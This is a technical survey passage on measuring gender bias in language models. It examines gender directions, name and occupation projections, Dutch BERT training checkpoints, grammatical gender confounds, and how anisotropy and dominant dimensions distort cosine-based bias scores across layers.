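Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, tied the direction more closely to the models' outputs. They gave eight chat models sentences about people and asked for the gender of the person described. For each sentence, they subtracted the probability of a male answer from that of a female answer. They then subtracted the average vector of neutral sentences from each sentence's vector, because zero might not be the neutral point. The direction was the difference between the average vectors of the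 "female" and "male" sentences, with more weight given to sentences where the two probabilities were further apart.

The researchers calculated a direction at every layer and chose the one that best separated the answers on other sentences. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, this was layer 25, where the correlation between projection and answer was 0.98. The best direction calculated from unweighted averages had a correlation of 0.84. Some correlation is expected because the researchers built the direction from the same kind of answers. The result shows that a single direction can capture most of the information behind this answer, but the answer may come from a word like *mother* as well as from a stereotype.

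### From ELMo to four newer models

Researchers using contextual embeddings must choose which sentences to take the vectors of *she* and *he* from. In 2019, Basta and colleagues took sentences containing a gendered word, replaced that word with its opposite-gender counterpart, and applied principal component analysis to the differences between ELMo's vectors. They found one dominant component. Zhao and colleagues found two in ELMo and related them to the gender of the context and the gender associated with the occupation word.

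An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, applied this approach to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, which are decoders with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. They kept nine of the ten original pairs and dropped *Mary* and *John* because they planned to measure first names and did not want names to define the gender direction.

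They took 3,000 Wikipedia sentences for each gendered word and copied each sentence with the gendered words swapped, which gave 6,000 contexts per word. They then averaged each word's vectors over its contexts. Because *she* and *he* appeared in matching sentences, a difference in topic could not explain the difference between their vectors.

The first component accounted for 32% to 42% of the variation among the nine differences, compared with 18% for ten random word pairs in Llama. An and colleagues conclude that the first component contains most of the information about gender. The percentages alone do not establish this, because more than half of the variation in every model lies outside that component, and some of it may also concern gender. In Mistral, the second component accounted for another 22%.

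To test the direction, the researchers used 470 first names of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans and labelled each name by the sex of most people who have it. They put every name into the same 240 Wikipedia sentences and averaged each name's vectors. They trained a classifier on 70% of the names to predict the label from either the full vector or only its projection onto the direction, and tested it on the rest, with five different splits.

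| Model | Variation on first component | Accuracy, full vector | Accuracy, projection | Accuracy, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 39.2% | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 41.9% | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

Labelling every name female would be right 54% of the time, so the random directions perform close to chance and the gender direction performs clearly better. The second component did little better than chance in any model, including Mistral, so the researchers used only the first component.

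In OLMo and Phi, the projection did better than the full vector it came from. That is possible only because the classifier made poor use of the full vector. With thousands of numbers per name and about 330 names to learn from, it probably picked up chance patterns. A better classifier might have found more gender information in the full vector than the projection contains, so the table doesn't show that the line preserves all the gender information in a name.

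An and colleagues do not say which layer their vectors come from. This makes their results hard to reproduce or compare, because accuracy for names in Llama-3.2-3B ranged from chance to 71.7% depending on the layer. They later find that a name's vector changes with the occupation in the sentence, so the vectors in that experiment cannot come from the input layer.

### Where the names fall

The researchers compared each name's projection with the percentage of people with that name who are women, according to US Social Security data. They also asked each model whether a person with that name was male or female, and recorded the probability of *female* relative to *male*. Most names belong almost entirely to one sex, so the researchers stretched the percentages at the extremes. For example, 0–2% became 0–10%.

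| Model | Correlation of projection with name statistics | Correlation of answer with name statistics | Correlation of projection with answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

All the correlations are positive and significant, so names more common among women tend to lie further towards the female end. But the models' answers follow the name statistics much more closely than the projections do. In Mistral, the projections account for about 16% of the variation in the statistics, and the answers account for about 82%. The model evidently contains information about the names that this direction does not capture, or that appears only in other layers.

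The plots also confirm that a projection of zero is not gender-neutral. In Llama and Mistral, nearly all projections are negative, even for names that almost only women have, while in Phi most are positive. Anyone who treated zero as the boundary between male and female names would wrongly conclude that Llama represents nearly every name as male.

The next experiment tested whether an occupation moves a name along the line. The researchers prompted the model with a statement that a person with a given name had a certain occupation, then repeated the name and asked whether the person was male or female. They used 28 occupations and compared the first two mentions of the name. In a decoder, the occupation can't affect the first mention because it comes later in the prompt. The second mention could differ just because the name is repeated, so the researchers also ran the prompt with the word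 *person* in place of an occupation.

In all four models, occupations held mostly by women moved names towards the female end, and those held mostly by men moved them towards the male end. The probability of the answer *female* shifted in the same way. For example, *nurse* made the name *Jody* more female, and *comedian* made it more male. Names used by both sexes moved more than strongly male or female names, except in OLMo, where the occupation also had a large effect on strongly gendered names.

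This is stronger evidence of a gender association than a comparison of word lists, because only the occupation changes. It does not show that the association is a mistake. If a name is equally common among men and women and most nurses are women, a nurse with that name is more likely to be a woman, and a shift in that direction is statistically correct. The shift becomes a problem when the sentence or the task gives no reason to guess the person's gender.

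### Predicting occupations from biographies

An and colleagues then tested whether the projection is related to errors in a task where gender should not matter. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies with names and pronouns already removed. For each of 28 occupations, they took 135 biographies of women and 135 of men, inserted each of the 470 names in turn and asked the models for the person's occupation. This required 3,553,200 prompts per model, or about 14.2 million in total, though the paper says only "over 12 million".

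Changing the name sometimes changed the answer. Llama identified the writer of a book of sports-themed Christian devotions as a pastor when the name was *Luis* or *Logan*, but as a journalist when it was *Alejandra* or *Khadijah*. It identified a nutrition specialist as a dietitian when the name was *Bonnie*, but as a personal trainer when it was *Hunter*. (The second biography mentions pregnancy and "becoming a new mom", so removing the names and pronouns did not remove every sign of gender.)

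For each occupation, the researchers calculated two coefficients across the 470 names. The bias coefficient is the correlation between how female a name is in the Social Security data and how often the model identifies the occupation correctly. The internal coefficient is the rank correlation between the name's projection and the probability the model gives to the correct occupation. Positive values mean the model predicts the occupation better for female names. The table gives some of Llama's results.

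| Occupation | Women among the biographies | Bias coefficient | Internal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 93% | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 91% | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Journalist | 50% | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Teacher | 60% | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Professor | 45% | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Accountant | 37% | −0.10 | −0.42 |
| Surgeon | 15% | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Pastor | 24% | −0.55 | −0.65 |

Across the 28 occupations, the correlation between the two coefficients was 0.61 in Llama, 0.76 in Mistral, 0.86 in OLMo and 0.90 in Phi. An and colleagues call the agreement in Llama and Mistral moderate and conclude that the projection does not reliably detect bias. The projection barely detected the strong effect for nurses in Llama and indicated a large effect for professors, where there was almost none. The coefficients had opposite signs for nine occupations, though some of the values were close to zero.

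Even the higher correlations don't show that the projection could replace a behavioural test. The internal coefficient already includes the model's output, since it uses the probability of the correct occupation. If the projection roughly follows the gender of a name, and the probability roughly follows the rate of correct answers, the two coefficients will tend to agree whether or not the model uses the gender direction to choose an occupation.

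OLMo and Phi also have the weakest bias coefficients, all between −0.32 and 0.32, so their high correlations concern the ranking of occupations by fairly small effects. The coefficients measure how consistently accuracy changes with a name's gender, not how much it changes. In Llama, the rate of correct answers varied by roughly 15 percentage points across names for both dietitians and pastors.

### What else a name carries

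First names differ in frequency and tokenization as well as gender. An (2025), in *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, cites Wolfe and Caliskan's 2021 finding that White male names, which are more often single tokens, also occur most often in training text. A classifier that seems to detect gender could therefore be partly detecting how common a name is or whether the tokenizer splits it.

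To separate these influences, An and Rudinger tested 686 names in a BERT model that answered multiple-choice questions about social situations. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing particular words, such as *violent*. They found differences between groups that the splitting of names into tokens does not explain, but the number of tokens also had an effect among names of the same race and gender. Training on extra examples with the names swapped did not remove the differences, which suggests that they came mainly from BERT's original training.

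In the study of the four newer models, race is partly confounded with how ambiguous a name's gender is. Of the 52 names whose bearers are 25% to 75% female, 18 are Asian and none are Hispanic, although the full list has 90 Asian and 67 Hispanic names. The finding that ambiguous names move more when the prompt mentions an occupation may therefore partly reflect how the models treat Asian names. Rare names may also move more because the models have learned less about them. An and colleagues acknowledge such effects but do not separate them from gender.

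A name can also suggest a person's age, because names go in and out of fashion. Most of these problems don't affect the gender direction itself, since the nine pairs contain no names, but they do affect where names fall on it. A fairer comparison would match male and female names on race, frequency, typical age and number of tokens before comparing their projections.

### What one line misses

Removing the gender direction from a set of vectors does not necessarily remove gender from them. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave an early example with *softball* and *football*. *Receptionist* lay much closer to *softball*, probably because both words had female associations. To measure how much of the similarity between two words $w$ and $v$ comes from the gender direction, they removed that direction from both vectors, which leaves $w_\perp$ and $v_\perp$, and calculated the relative change:

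$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-\cos(w_\perp,v_\perp)}{w\cdot v}$$

The result was 67% for *receptionist* and *softball*, but 20% for *bookkeeper* and *softball*. After debiasing, *receptionist* dropped out of the five occupations closest to the *softball* end of the line, but *bookkeeper* remained. If *bookkeeper* was there because of gender, the direction had captured only part of its gender association.

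*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) argued that debiasing methods of this kind hide gender associations in word vectors without removing them. Stereotypically female words can remain close to one another even when their projections on the gender direction are all zero. An embedding can therefore have zero direct bias and still have a strong gender pattern in the rest of the space.

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced a method that removes more than one direction. It trains a classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier uses, then repeats the process on what is left. When An applied this method and several others to the BERT model that answered questions about social situations, male and female names still produced different patterns of errors, as did names associated with different races.

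Results on newer models are similar. Cyberey and colleagues removed each vector's projection on their gender direction at one layer while the model was running. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, the typical gap between the probabilities of a female and a male answer fell from 0.65 to 0.02, so that model does rely on the direction for this task. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap fell only from 0.65 to 0.32, even though the projection had correlated with the answer at 0.98 before the change. A direction can therefore predict the answer almost perfectly even when gender also affects the answer in other ways.

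*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports the opposite combination in Llama-2-7B, where the output changed but the gender information stayed. Adding a vector that pushed towards the other gender made the model favour words of that gender in 92.6% of cases. Yet new classifiers recovered the original gender from the altered vectors with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the change, probably because the push moved the two groups in opposite directions and made them easier to tell apart. The paper's own nonlinear method reduced this accuracy to 63.3%, but it also lowered the accuracy of recovering the person's profession from 56.2% to 49.5%.

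The line is also binary, because word pairs such as *she* and *he* can only define an axis with a male end and a female end. An and colleagues note that this axis may underrepresent other gender identities, and Cyberey and colleagues describe their single dimension as a simplifying assumption. A position in the middle is ambiguous because it could belong to a name that men and women bear equally often, a rare name that the model has learned little about, or a word unrelated to gender.

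Adding other gender terms to the word lists might not solve the problem, because models may represent those terms poorly. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) examined which gender terms models predict after descriptions of sex characteristics. The two largest models it tested, from the Llama and Mixtral families, linked male characteristics with men and female ones with women in all ten contexts. Several models gave *genderqueer*, *genderfluid* and *two-spirit* probabilities below the study's baseline. If the vectors of these words mostly reflect their rarity in the training text, their positions on a gender axis would be weak evidence of how a model treats the people they describe.

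## Do explicit gender cues change how an occupation is represented?

If the vector for *plumber* reflects the pronoun's gender, it should lie further towards the female side in "She is a plumber" than in "He is a plumber". Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested this on a Dutch BERT model. Changing the subject from a man to a woman rarely moved an occupation word from the male side to the female side, but adding a female ending to the word itself usually did. An and colleagues tested the reverse effect, in which occupations moved first names along the gender direction.

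### How gender information appears during training

Klein and colleagues trained their model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words, so any gender association had to come from those books. This also gave them checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from every stage of training. The model has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, like the smaller English BERT, and was trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the text.

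At each checkpoint, the researchers collected final-layer vectors for up to 200 occurrences of each gendered word, such as *broer* (brother) and *zus* (sister). They left out *zij*, which means both "she" and "they", and *haar*, which means both "her" and "hair". The paper reports 60 word pairs, but its table lists only 31. The researchers used the weights of a linear classifier as the gender direction and tested each classifier on words held out from its training.

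The classifier's accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance, to 68% by the end of the second epoch. It passed 92% at around epoch 20 and then barely changed. The model's errors in predicting masked words also dropped suddenly between epochs 16 and 20, so gender may have become easier to separate because the model was getting better at Dutch overall. The researchers did not track another distinction, such as singular and plural nouns, so we can't tell whether a model learns gender unusually early or late.

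The design follows that of *The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022), which tracked a recurrent network as it learned from English Wikipedia. Klein and colleagues report that gender separation in that network peaked by the third epoch. As training continued, gender information also became concentrated in fewer of the numbers in the network's input vectors, but it was spread out in the final layer of the Dutch BERT. There, a classifier that used only the most informative number, the 211th, reached 77% accuracy, while removing that number left the full classifier's accuracy above 92%.

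Klein and colleagues conclude that the model has no single "gender unit". They also see support for Ravfogel and colleagues' view that gender occupies many directions, but this doesn't follow. All the gender information could lie along a single direction, with a little of the gender difference in each of the 768 dimensions. Removing one dimension would then change almost nothing.

Classifiers that used one number at a time recognised male words more reliably than female ones. For several of the numbers, they identified fewer than 10% of the female words. The researchers suggest that male gender works as a default in the model, while a few specialised numbers represent female gender. However, their dataset contained slightly more male vectors (5,170) than female ones (4,798). If a number contains no information about gender, a classifier is most accurate if it labels every word male, and so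 misses every female word. This imbalance could therefore explain some of the asymmetry.

Bias scores can also vary even when gender separation is stable. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that these scores fluctuate across training checkpoints in BERT and RoBERTa. Another Dutch model, or the same one stopped at a different point in training, might have given different results for occupations.

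### The same occupation with a male and a female subject

For the main test, Klein and colleagues wrote 5,148 sentences following the pattern "De vrouw is een directeur" (The woman is a director). The subjects were pronouns and nouns such as *de man* and *de oma* (the grandmother). The paper lists 46 occupations and classes each as female if women held more than half of its jobs in 2024, according to Dutch statistics, and as male otherwise. The list does not include *loodgieter* (plumber), the paper's standard example.

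Each of these occupations has two forms in Dutch. The plain form, such as *directeur* or *verpleger* (nurse), was historically male, but speakers now use it for anyone. The female form has its own ending, as in *directrice* and *verpleegster*, and refers only to women. The researchers paired female subjects with both forms and male subjects with the plain form only, because "De man is een verpleegster" is ungrammatical.

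They projected the occupation word's final-layer vector onto the gender direction and counted a sentence as correct if the projection fell on the side that matched the subject's gender.

| Sentences | Accuracy when the job fits the stereotype | Accuracy when it contradicts the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82.5% | 43.7% |
| Male subject, plain form | 93% | 40% |
| Female subject, both forms | 78% | 46% |
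| Female subject, plain form | 60% | 9% |
| Female subject, female form | 97% | 83% |

The effect of the subject is easier to see when the same figures are restated as how often each kind of word fell on the female side.

| Occupation word | With a male subject | With a female subject |
|---|---|---|
| Male occupation, plain form | 7% | 9% |
| Female occupation, plain form | 60% | 60% |
| Male occupation, female form | not tested | 83% |
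| Female occupation, female form | not tested | 97% |

Replacing a man with a woman raised the share of male occupations on the female side by only two percentage points and made no difference for female occupations. But replacing masculine job titles with their feminine forms, such as *directeur* with *directrice*, raised the share on the female side from 9% to 83%.

The female forms also account for most of the apparent difference between male and female subjects. When the job contradicted the stereotype, accuracy fell by 53 points for male subjects and 32 for female subjects, and Klein and colleagues infer that a man in a female occupation disrupts the representation more. The average for female subjects, however, includes the female forms, which nearly always score well. With plain forms alone, accuracy for female subjects falls by 51 points.

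The 5,148 sentences provide less evidence than their number suggests. If the subject has almost no effect, each plain word is probably on the same side in nearly every sentence. The 60% would then mean that about 16 of the 27 female occupations are on the female side, and the 9% would mean that one or two of the 19 male occupations are. But the paper's significance tests treat the sentences as independent. Many of the occupations are also only mildly stereotyped by the researchers' own statistics, since women make up 41% of artists (a "male" job) and 63% of bartenders (a "female" one).

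### Whether the cue is missing or lies in another direction

Klein and colleagues conclude that context often fails to override associations from training, but they limit this conclusion to the direction they measured. The limit matters because they estimated that direction from words like *brother* and *sister*, which are gendered by definition. The gender of the person an occupation word refers to could change the word's vector along a different direction.

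In an invented example with two numbers per vector, the first number reflects the gender of the word itself and the second reflects the gender of the person. *Brother* is at (3, 1) and *sister* is at (−3, −1), because the two genders always match for these words. A linear classifier trained on them separates male from female along the direction (3, 1). Suppose *director* is at (2, 1) after *he* and at (2, −1) after *she*. The second number changes from male to female, but the dot products with (3, 1) are 7 and 5. Both are positive, so the classifier labels both vectors male. Anyone who looked only at the labels would conclude that the pronoun had no effect.

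ELMo has two gender components, one for the context and one for the occupation, which suggests that explicit gender cues can change how an occupation is represented. Zhao and colleagues, who found these components, also trained a classifier to predict a person's gender from the vector of the occupation word in sentences like "the engineer went back to her home". It was right for 95.1% of the men and 80.6% of the women. The researchers had added a gender-swapped copy of each sentence, so the occupation alone could not predict gender, and the classifier must have picked up the effect of words like *her* on the occupation's vector.

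The ELMo classifier had advantages over the Dutch one because it was trained on occupation words rather than family words and could draw a curved boundary instead of a flat one. But its test set was small, with 62 examples before the swapped copies were added. Training a similar classifier on the Dutch model's vectors for occupation words with known referents would show whether those vectors lack information about the subject.

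The scoring could also hide an effect because it records only which side of zero a word is on. A female subject could move *directeur* a long way towards the female side without changing the score. Zero may also be the wrong boundary, since the classifier's formula includes a constant that shifts the boundary, but the formula for projecting occupation words leaves it out. The average projection of each word with male and with female subjects would be more informative than the accuracy.

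Even if the subject does have little effect, the result may be specific to this model. It was trained on 26 million words, less than a hundredth of the roughly 3.3 billion used for Google's original BERT. A text collection that small will contain few women described as metalworkers or truck drivers, so the model may not have learned to combine a subject's gender with an occupation. The test sentences are also short and sometimes odd. The subjects include *de bruid* (the bride) and *de peetmoeder* (the godmother), and sentences like "The godmother is a metalworker" are rare in novels.

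The researchers used only the final layer, which BERT uses directly to predict masked words. The vector there helps identify the word *directeur*, and the director's gender is of little use for this. An earlier layer could contain more information about the subject, and Klein and colleagues recommend a layer-by-layer analysis.

### Related tests on larger and newer models

Katsarou, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Shanahan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Contextualized Embeddings*, provide a baseline for sentences without any gender cue. They used T5, an encoder-decoder model from Google, and put nine occupations into 149 everyday sentences such as "The nurse is walking". *Nurse*, *receptionist* and *homemaker* lay towards *she*, and *programmer*, *engineer* and *surgeon* lay towards *he*. The gap between the two groups was wider in larger versions of T5. They did not test whether a pronoun elsewhere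 in the sentence would shift these words towards *she* or *he*.

The researchers argue that T5 has a stable gender direction because the distance and the angle between *he* and *she* hardly varied across the sentences. But both can stay the same while the direction from one word to the other changes, so they also needed to check whether the difference between *she* and *he* pointed the same way in every sentence.

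In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on texts where an explicit cue conflicts with a stereotype. In a typical example, the text refers to a technician as *they* and then to a customer as *she*, and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. The stated pronoun is *they*, the stereotypical one is *he* and the most recent one is *she*.

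To test which of these influences affect the prediction, the researchers ran each model on two versions of the text, copied part of an internal vector from one run into the other, and checked whether the predicted pronoun changed as expected. Across six models, copying the part for the stated pronoun produced the expected change in 52% to 93% of cases, and copying the part for the stereotype did so in 38% to 95%. The lowest figure is close to chance, since there were three pronouns to choose from, but in most of the models both influences clearly affect the answer.

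The parts for the stated pronoun and the stereotype overlapped, while the part for the most recent pronoun was more distinct. ELMo seemed to keep an explicit cue and a stereotype in separate directions, and this result weakens the idea that newer models do the same. But the test concerns the choice of a later pronoun, so it doesn't show where the word *technician* itself would fall on a gender direction.

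Trinley and colleagues also conclude that the models rely mainly on the stereotype and the most recent pronoun, but the evidence for this is weaker. They combined the three influences in a simple formula and compared its pronoun probabilities with the models' own, on a scale where 1 means identical. The full formula scored 0.92 to 0.995, the stereotype alone 0.87 to 0.99, and the stated pronoun alone 0.70 to 0.98. Because a single influence can score nearly as high as all three together, the scores give little basis for ranking them.

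Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, found a similar overlap in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. They looked for the smallest set of connections in each model that could reproduce most of its behaviour on a task. In Llama, the set they found with stereotyped prompts, such as "The nurse identifies as", fully reproduced the model's behaviour on prompts that state the gender, such as "She identifies as". Both prompts lead to the same answer, *female*, so some overlap is to be expected. It is still a practical problem, because disabling the neurons behind stereotyped answers also damaged the models' ability to match *woman* with *she*.

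Newer models usually match an explicit pronoun in their outputs. *ProText* (2026) reports that models misgendered people in under 5% of cases when the input text contained a gendered pronoun. When the text used *they* or no pronoun, the models often added a gendered one that followed the stereotype, such as *she* for a nurse. The low error rate with gendered pronouns is compatible with the Dutch result, because a transformer's attention can take the gender directly from an earlier *she* when the model needs a pronoun, even if the vector for *plumber* never changes.

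### Why grammatical gender confounds the measure

In German, as in Spanish and French, articles and some other words change to match a noun's grammatical gender. In the German sentence "Meine Mutter, die Feuerwehrfrau, hatte einen guten Arbeitstag" (My mother, the firefighter, had a good day at work), *Meine* and *die* are feminine, and *Feuerwehrfrau* ends in the word for "woman". The sentence about a father uses *Mein*, *der* and *Feuerwehrmann*. A strong link between *Mutter* and *Feuerwehrfrau* could therefore come entirely from grammar.

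The example comes from *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (Bartl, Nissim and Gatt, 2020), which compares an English and a German BERT model. The study uses 5,400 sentences in each language and 60 occupations, divided into three groups of 20 based on US employment statistics. Shrestha and colleagues later applied their mixed-effects model to this study. Bartl and colleagues used the masked-probability score of Kurita and colleagues, which measures how much the occupation raises or lowers the probability of a word like *mother* or *father*.

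| Occupations | English, female words | English, male words | German, female words | German, male words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly female | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| Mostly male | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |

The English scores follow the employment statistics, but the German scores are almost the same for all three groups, so they can't reflect which jobs women do. A score of 2.14 means that the occupation word typically makes the female word about eight times as likely, and a score of 1.36 means that it makes the male word about four times as likely. Bartl and colleagues attribute the high scores to the gendered forms of the occupation words. They suggest that the scores are higher for women because feminine forms usually have an added ending such as *-in*, while masculine forms are the default.

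The German model could still contain stereotypes that the test missed. Each person word appeared only with the matching form of the occupation, so gender agreement raised every score and could have hidden smaller differences between jobs. The German job titles were also translations of American ones, and some feminine forms may be rare.

The same problem affects the Dutch study, although Dutch marks gender less consistently. The words that defined its gender direction include *koningin* (queen), *hertogin* (duchess) and *prinses* (princess). Some female occupation words have the same endings, such as *kokkin* (cook) and *kunstenares* (artist), so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the endings. If writers call a female teacher *lerares*, then the plain form *leraar* will refer mostly to men in their books, and its place on the male side could reflect that habit rather than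 a belief about teachers.

One remedy is to estimate a direction for grammatical gender from nouns for objects, then remove it. Xiao and Li did this for Spanish and French with four BERT-style models, in six combinations of model and language. When they estimated the direction from templates and removed it, the gap between masculine and feminine object nouns shrank by 96% to 99%, but 76% to 92% of the gap between pairs of occupation words such as *profesor* and *profesora* remained. Most of the gender difference in occupation words therefore seems to lie outside the grammatical direction.

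The choice between templates and natural sentences from Wikipedia made less difference than Xiao and Li suggest. Templates removed more of the gap between object nouns in all six combinations, but the difference was at most 1.6 percentage points. On the combined score, which also measures how well the gender of occupation words is preserved, templates did better in three combinations and Wikipedia sentences in the other three.

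The paper also describes its scores incorrectly. According to two of its formulas, the researchers removed a direction from each vector and then measured the vector's cosine with that same direction, which would always give zero. The reported scores must come from another calculation, probably one that uses the separate direction for social gender that the paper mentions elsewhere.

This method would be hard to apply to Dutch, because its nouns for objects are not consistently marked as masculine or feminine. Klein and colleagues propose using invented occupations instead, such as *blorateur* and *bloratrice*. Nobody has used these words for a man or a woman, so if *bloratrice* fell on the female side in a neutral sentence, the cause would have to be its ending.

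## Why can raw similarity scores from different layers not be compared directly?

Cosine similarities from different layers are on different scales, because two unrelated words can look dissimilar in one layer and almost identical in another. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured the average cosine between random pairs of tokens in the smaller version of BERT and found 0.07 at the input, 0.51 at layer 11 and 0.37 at layer 12. A cosine of 0.45 between *nurse* and *she* would be far above average at the input, slightly above average at layer 12 and below average at layer 11. Anyone who measures gender associations layer by layer, as Klein and colleagues recommended for their Dutch model, therefore has to separate changes in the associations from changes in the geometry of the whole layer.

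### How the vectors crowd together

Ethayarajh gave the first systematic account of this geometry in 2019. If a layer's vectors point equally in all directions, the average cosine between random words is 0. In ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, the average was above 0 in every layer except ELMo's input layer. This tendency to point in similar directions is called anisotropy, often described as the vectors lying in a narrow cone. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 at layer 12. BERT's average also tended to rise with depth, but it dropped sharply from layer 11 to layer 12.

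Ethayarajh also measured self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences. For a word $w$ with vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$ from $n$ sentences:

$$\text{SelfSim}(w)=\frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(v_j,v_k)$$

A self-similarity of 1 means that a word's vector points in the same direction in every sentence. A score of 0.95 is low if random words in the same layer average 0.99, because the word's own vectors are then less alike than those of unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore estimated the random-word average separately for each layer and subtracted it. The adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in all three models and was close to 0 in GPT-2's last layer. Words like *the*, *of* and *to* had some of the lowest values despite having few distinct meanings, so the variety of a word's contexts seems to affect self-similarity more than the number of its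 senses does.

In BERT, but not in GPT-2, words from the same sentence also had more similar embeddings than random words did. If a test takes the BERT embeddings of *she* and *nurse* from the same sentence, they could therefore be similar partly because the words share that sentence.

### What a shared component does to each measure

If *he* is at (1, 0) and *she* is at (0, 1), their cosine is 0. Adding a third component of 3 to both gives (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), which have a cosine of 9/10. The new component is the same for both words, so it contains no information about gender, but it changes most of the measures.

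| Measure | Without the shared component | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of *he* and *she* | 0 | 0.90 |
| A word identical to *he*: average cosine with the pair | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| The same word: cosine with *he* minus cosine with *she* | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Effect size for four other words | 1.76 | 1.76 |

The four words in the last row are *engineer* at (0.96, 0.28), *physicist* at (0.80, 0.60), *nurse* at (0.28, 0.96) and *dancer* at (0.60, 0.80). Their associations are 0.68, 0.20, −0.68 and −0.20. The shared component divides all four by ten, which leaves the WEAT effect size unchanged.

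If the shared component grows from one layer to the next, a graph of average cosines would wrongly suggest that words are moving closer to both genders, and a graph of differences would wrongly suggest that a stereotype is fading. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* proves that the largest possible difference for a single word depends on the vectors of the attribute words. In this example, the maximum falls from 1.41 to 0.45. Each layer has its own vectors for *he* and *she*, so the maximum also depends on the layer.

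The effect size stays exactly the same here only because all four words have vectors of equal length. If the original vector of *engineer* were twice as long, its cosines in two dimensions would not change. But the shared component would affect it less than it affects the other words, and the effect size would fall from 1.76 to 1.65.

Subtracting the random-word average, as Ethayarajh did, corrects the level of the scores but not their range. Self-similarity cannot exceed 1, so when random words average 0.99, the adjusted value cannot exceed 0.01, even if a word has the same vector in every sentence. The value near 0 in GPT-2's last layer is therefore weak evidence that context has changed the vectors. This limit also makes the ranking of models less reliable, and Guo and Caliskan relied on that ranking when they suggested that more contextual models have less bias. Dividing the adjusted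 value by 1 minus the random-word average would restore the range. In the example, the gap of 0.10 divided by (1 − 0.90) is 1 again. This correction works only when the shared component is the same for every word.

### A few dimensions with very large values

In real models, much of the shared component comes from a few of the vector's entries, or dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so we can calculate how much each dimension contributes.

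Timkey and van Schijndel averaged these terms over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The table shows the average cosine in selected layers and the share of it that came from the three largest contributors among 768 dimensions.

| Layer | GPT-2: average cosine | GPT-2: share from three dimensions | BERT: average cosine | BERT: share from three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 16% | 0.07 | 27% |
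| 4 | 0.55 | 72% | 0.28 | 79% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 67% | 0.33 | 68% |
| 11 | 0.64 | 81% | 0.51 | 89% |
| 12 | 0.89 | 97% | 0.37 | 70% |

In BERT's layers above the input layer, nearly all of the share came from a single dimension. The most extreme case was XLNet, another transformer from 2019, where one dimension in the last layer had an average value of 180 while the others averaged −0.08. In word2vec and GloVe, the average cosine was only 0.10 to 0.13, and no dimension contributed more than about a tenth of it.

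A dimension with the same large value for every word acts like the third component in the example. If the value is large but varies from word to word, it also changes which words look similar. Suppose the word identical to *he* had a third component of 6 while *he* and *she* kept theirs at 3. Its gap would be 0.05 instead of 0.10, even though its gender components were unchanged.

To measure this second effect, the researchers removed the dimension that contributed most, recalculated the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. The new cosines explained 5% in BERT's layer 11 and 21% in its layer 12. A list of the words most similar to *she* at layer 11 could therefore depend mainly on one of the 768 numbers in each vector. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% after removing one dimension and 23% after removing three. The paper gives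 identical figures for removing three and five dimensions in every layer of every transformer, so one set is probably a copying error.

The dominant dimensions often have unusual values for full stops and for the first token of a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between two first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens in other positions. This is a problem for templates that start with a name, such as "*John* is here." The software for GPT-2 normally adds no marker before the text, so the vectors for *John* and *Amy* would point in almost the same direction in that template, whatever their gender associations. Adding another word at the start would avoid this.

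Timkey and van Schijndel then repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the five dimensions that contributed most. The average cosine between random words did not exceed 0.25 in any layer of the four transformers. In every layer, including GPT-2's last, a word's vectors from different sentences were still clearly more similar to each other than the vectors of random words were. Context still changes the vectors, but the finding that a word's identity almost disappears in the upper layers came largely from a few dimensions.

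### What newer models show

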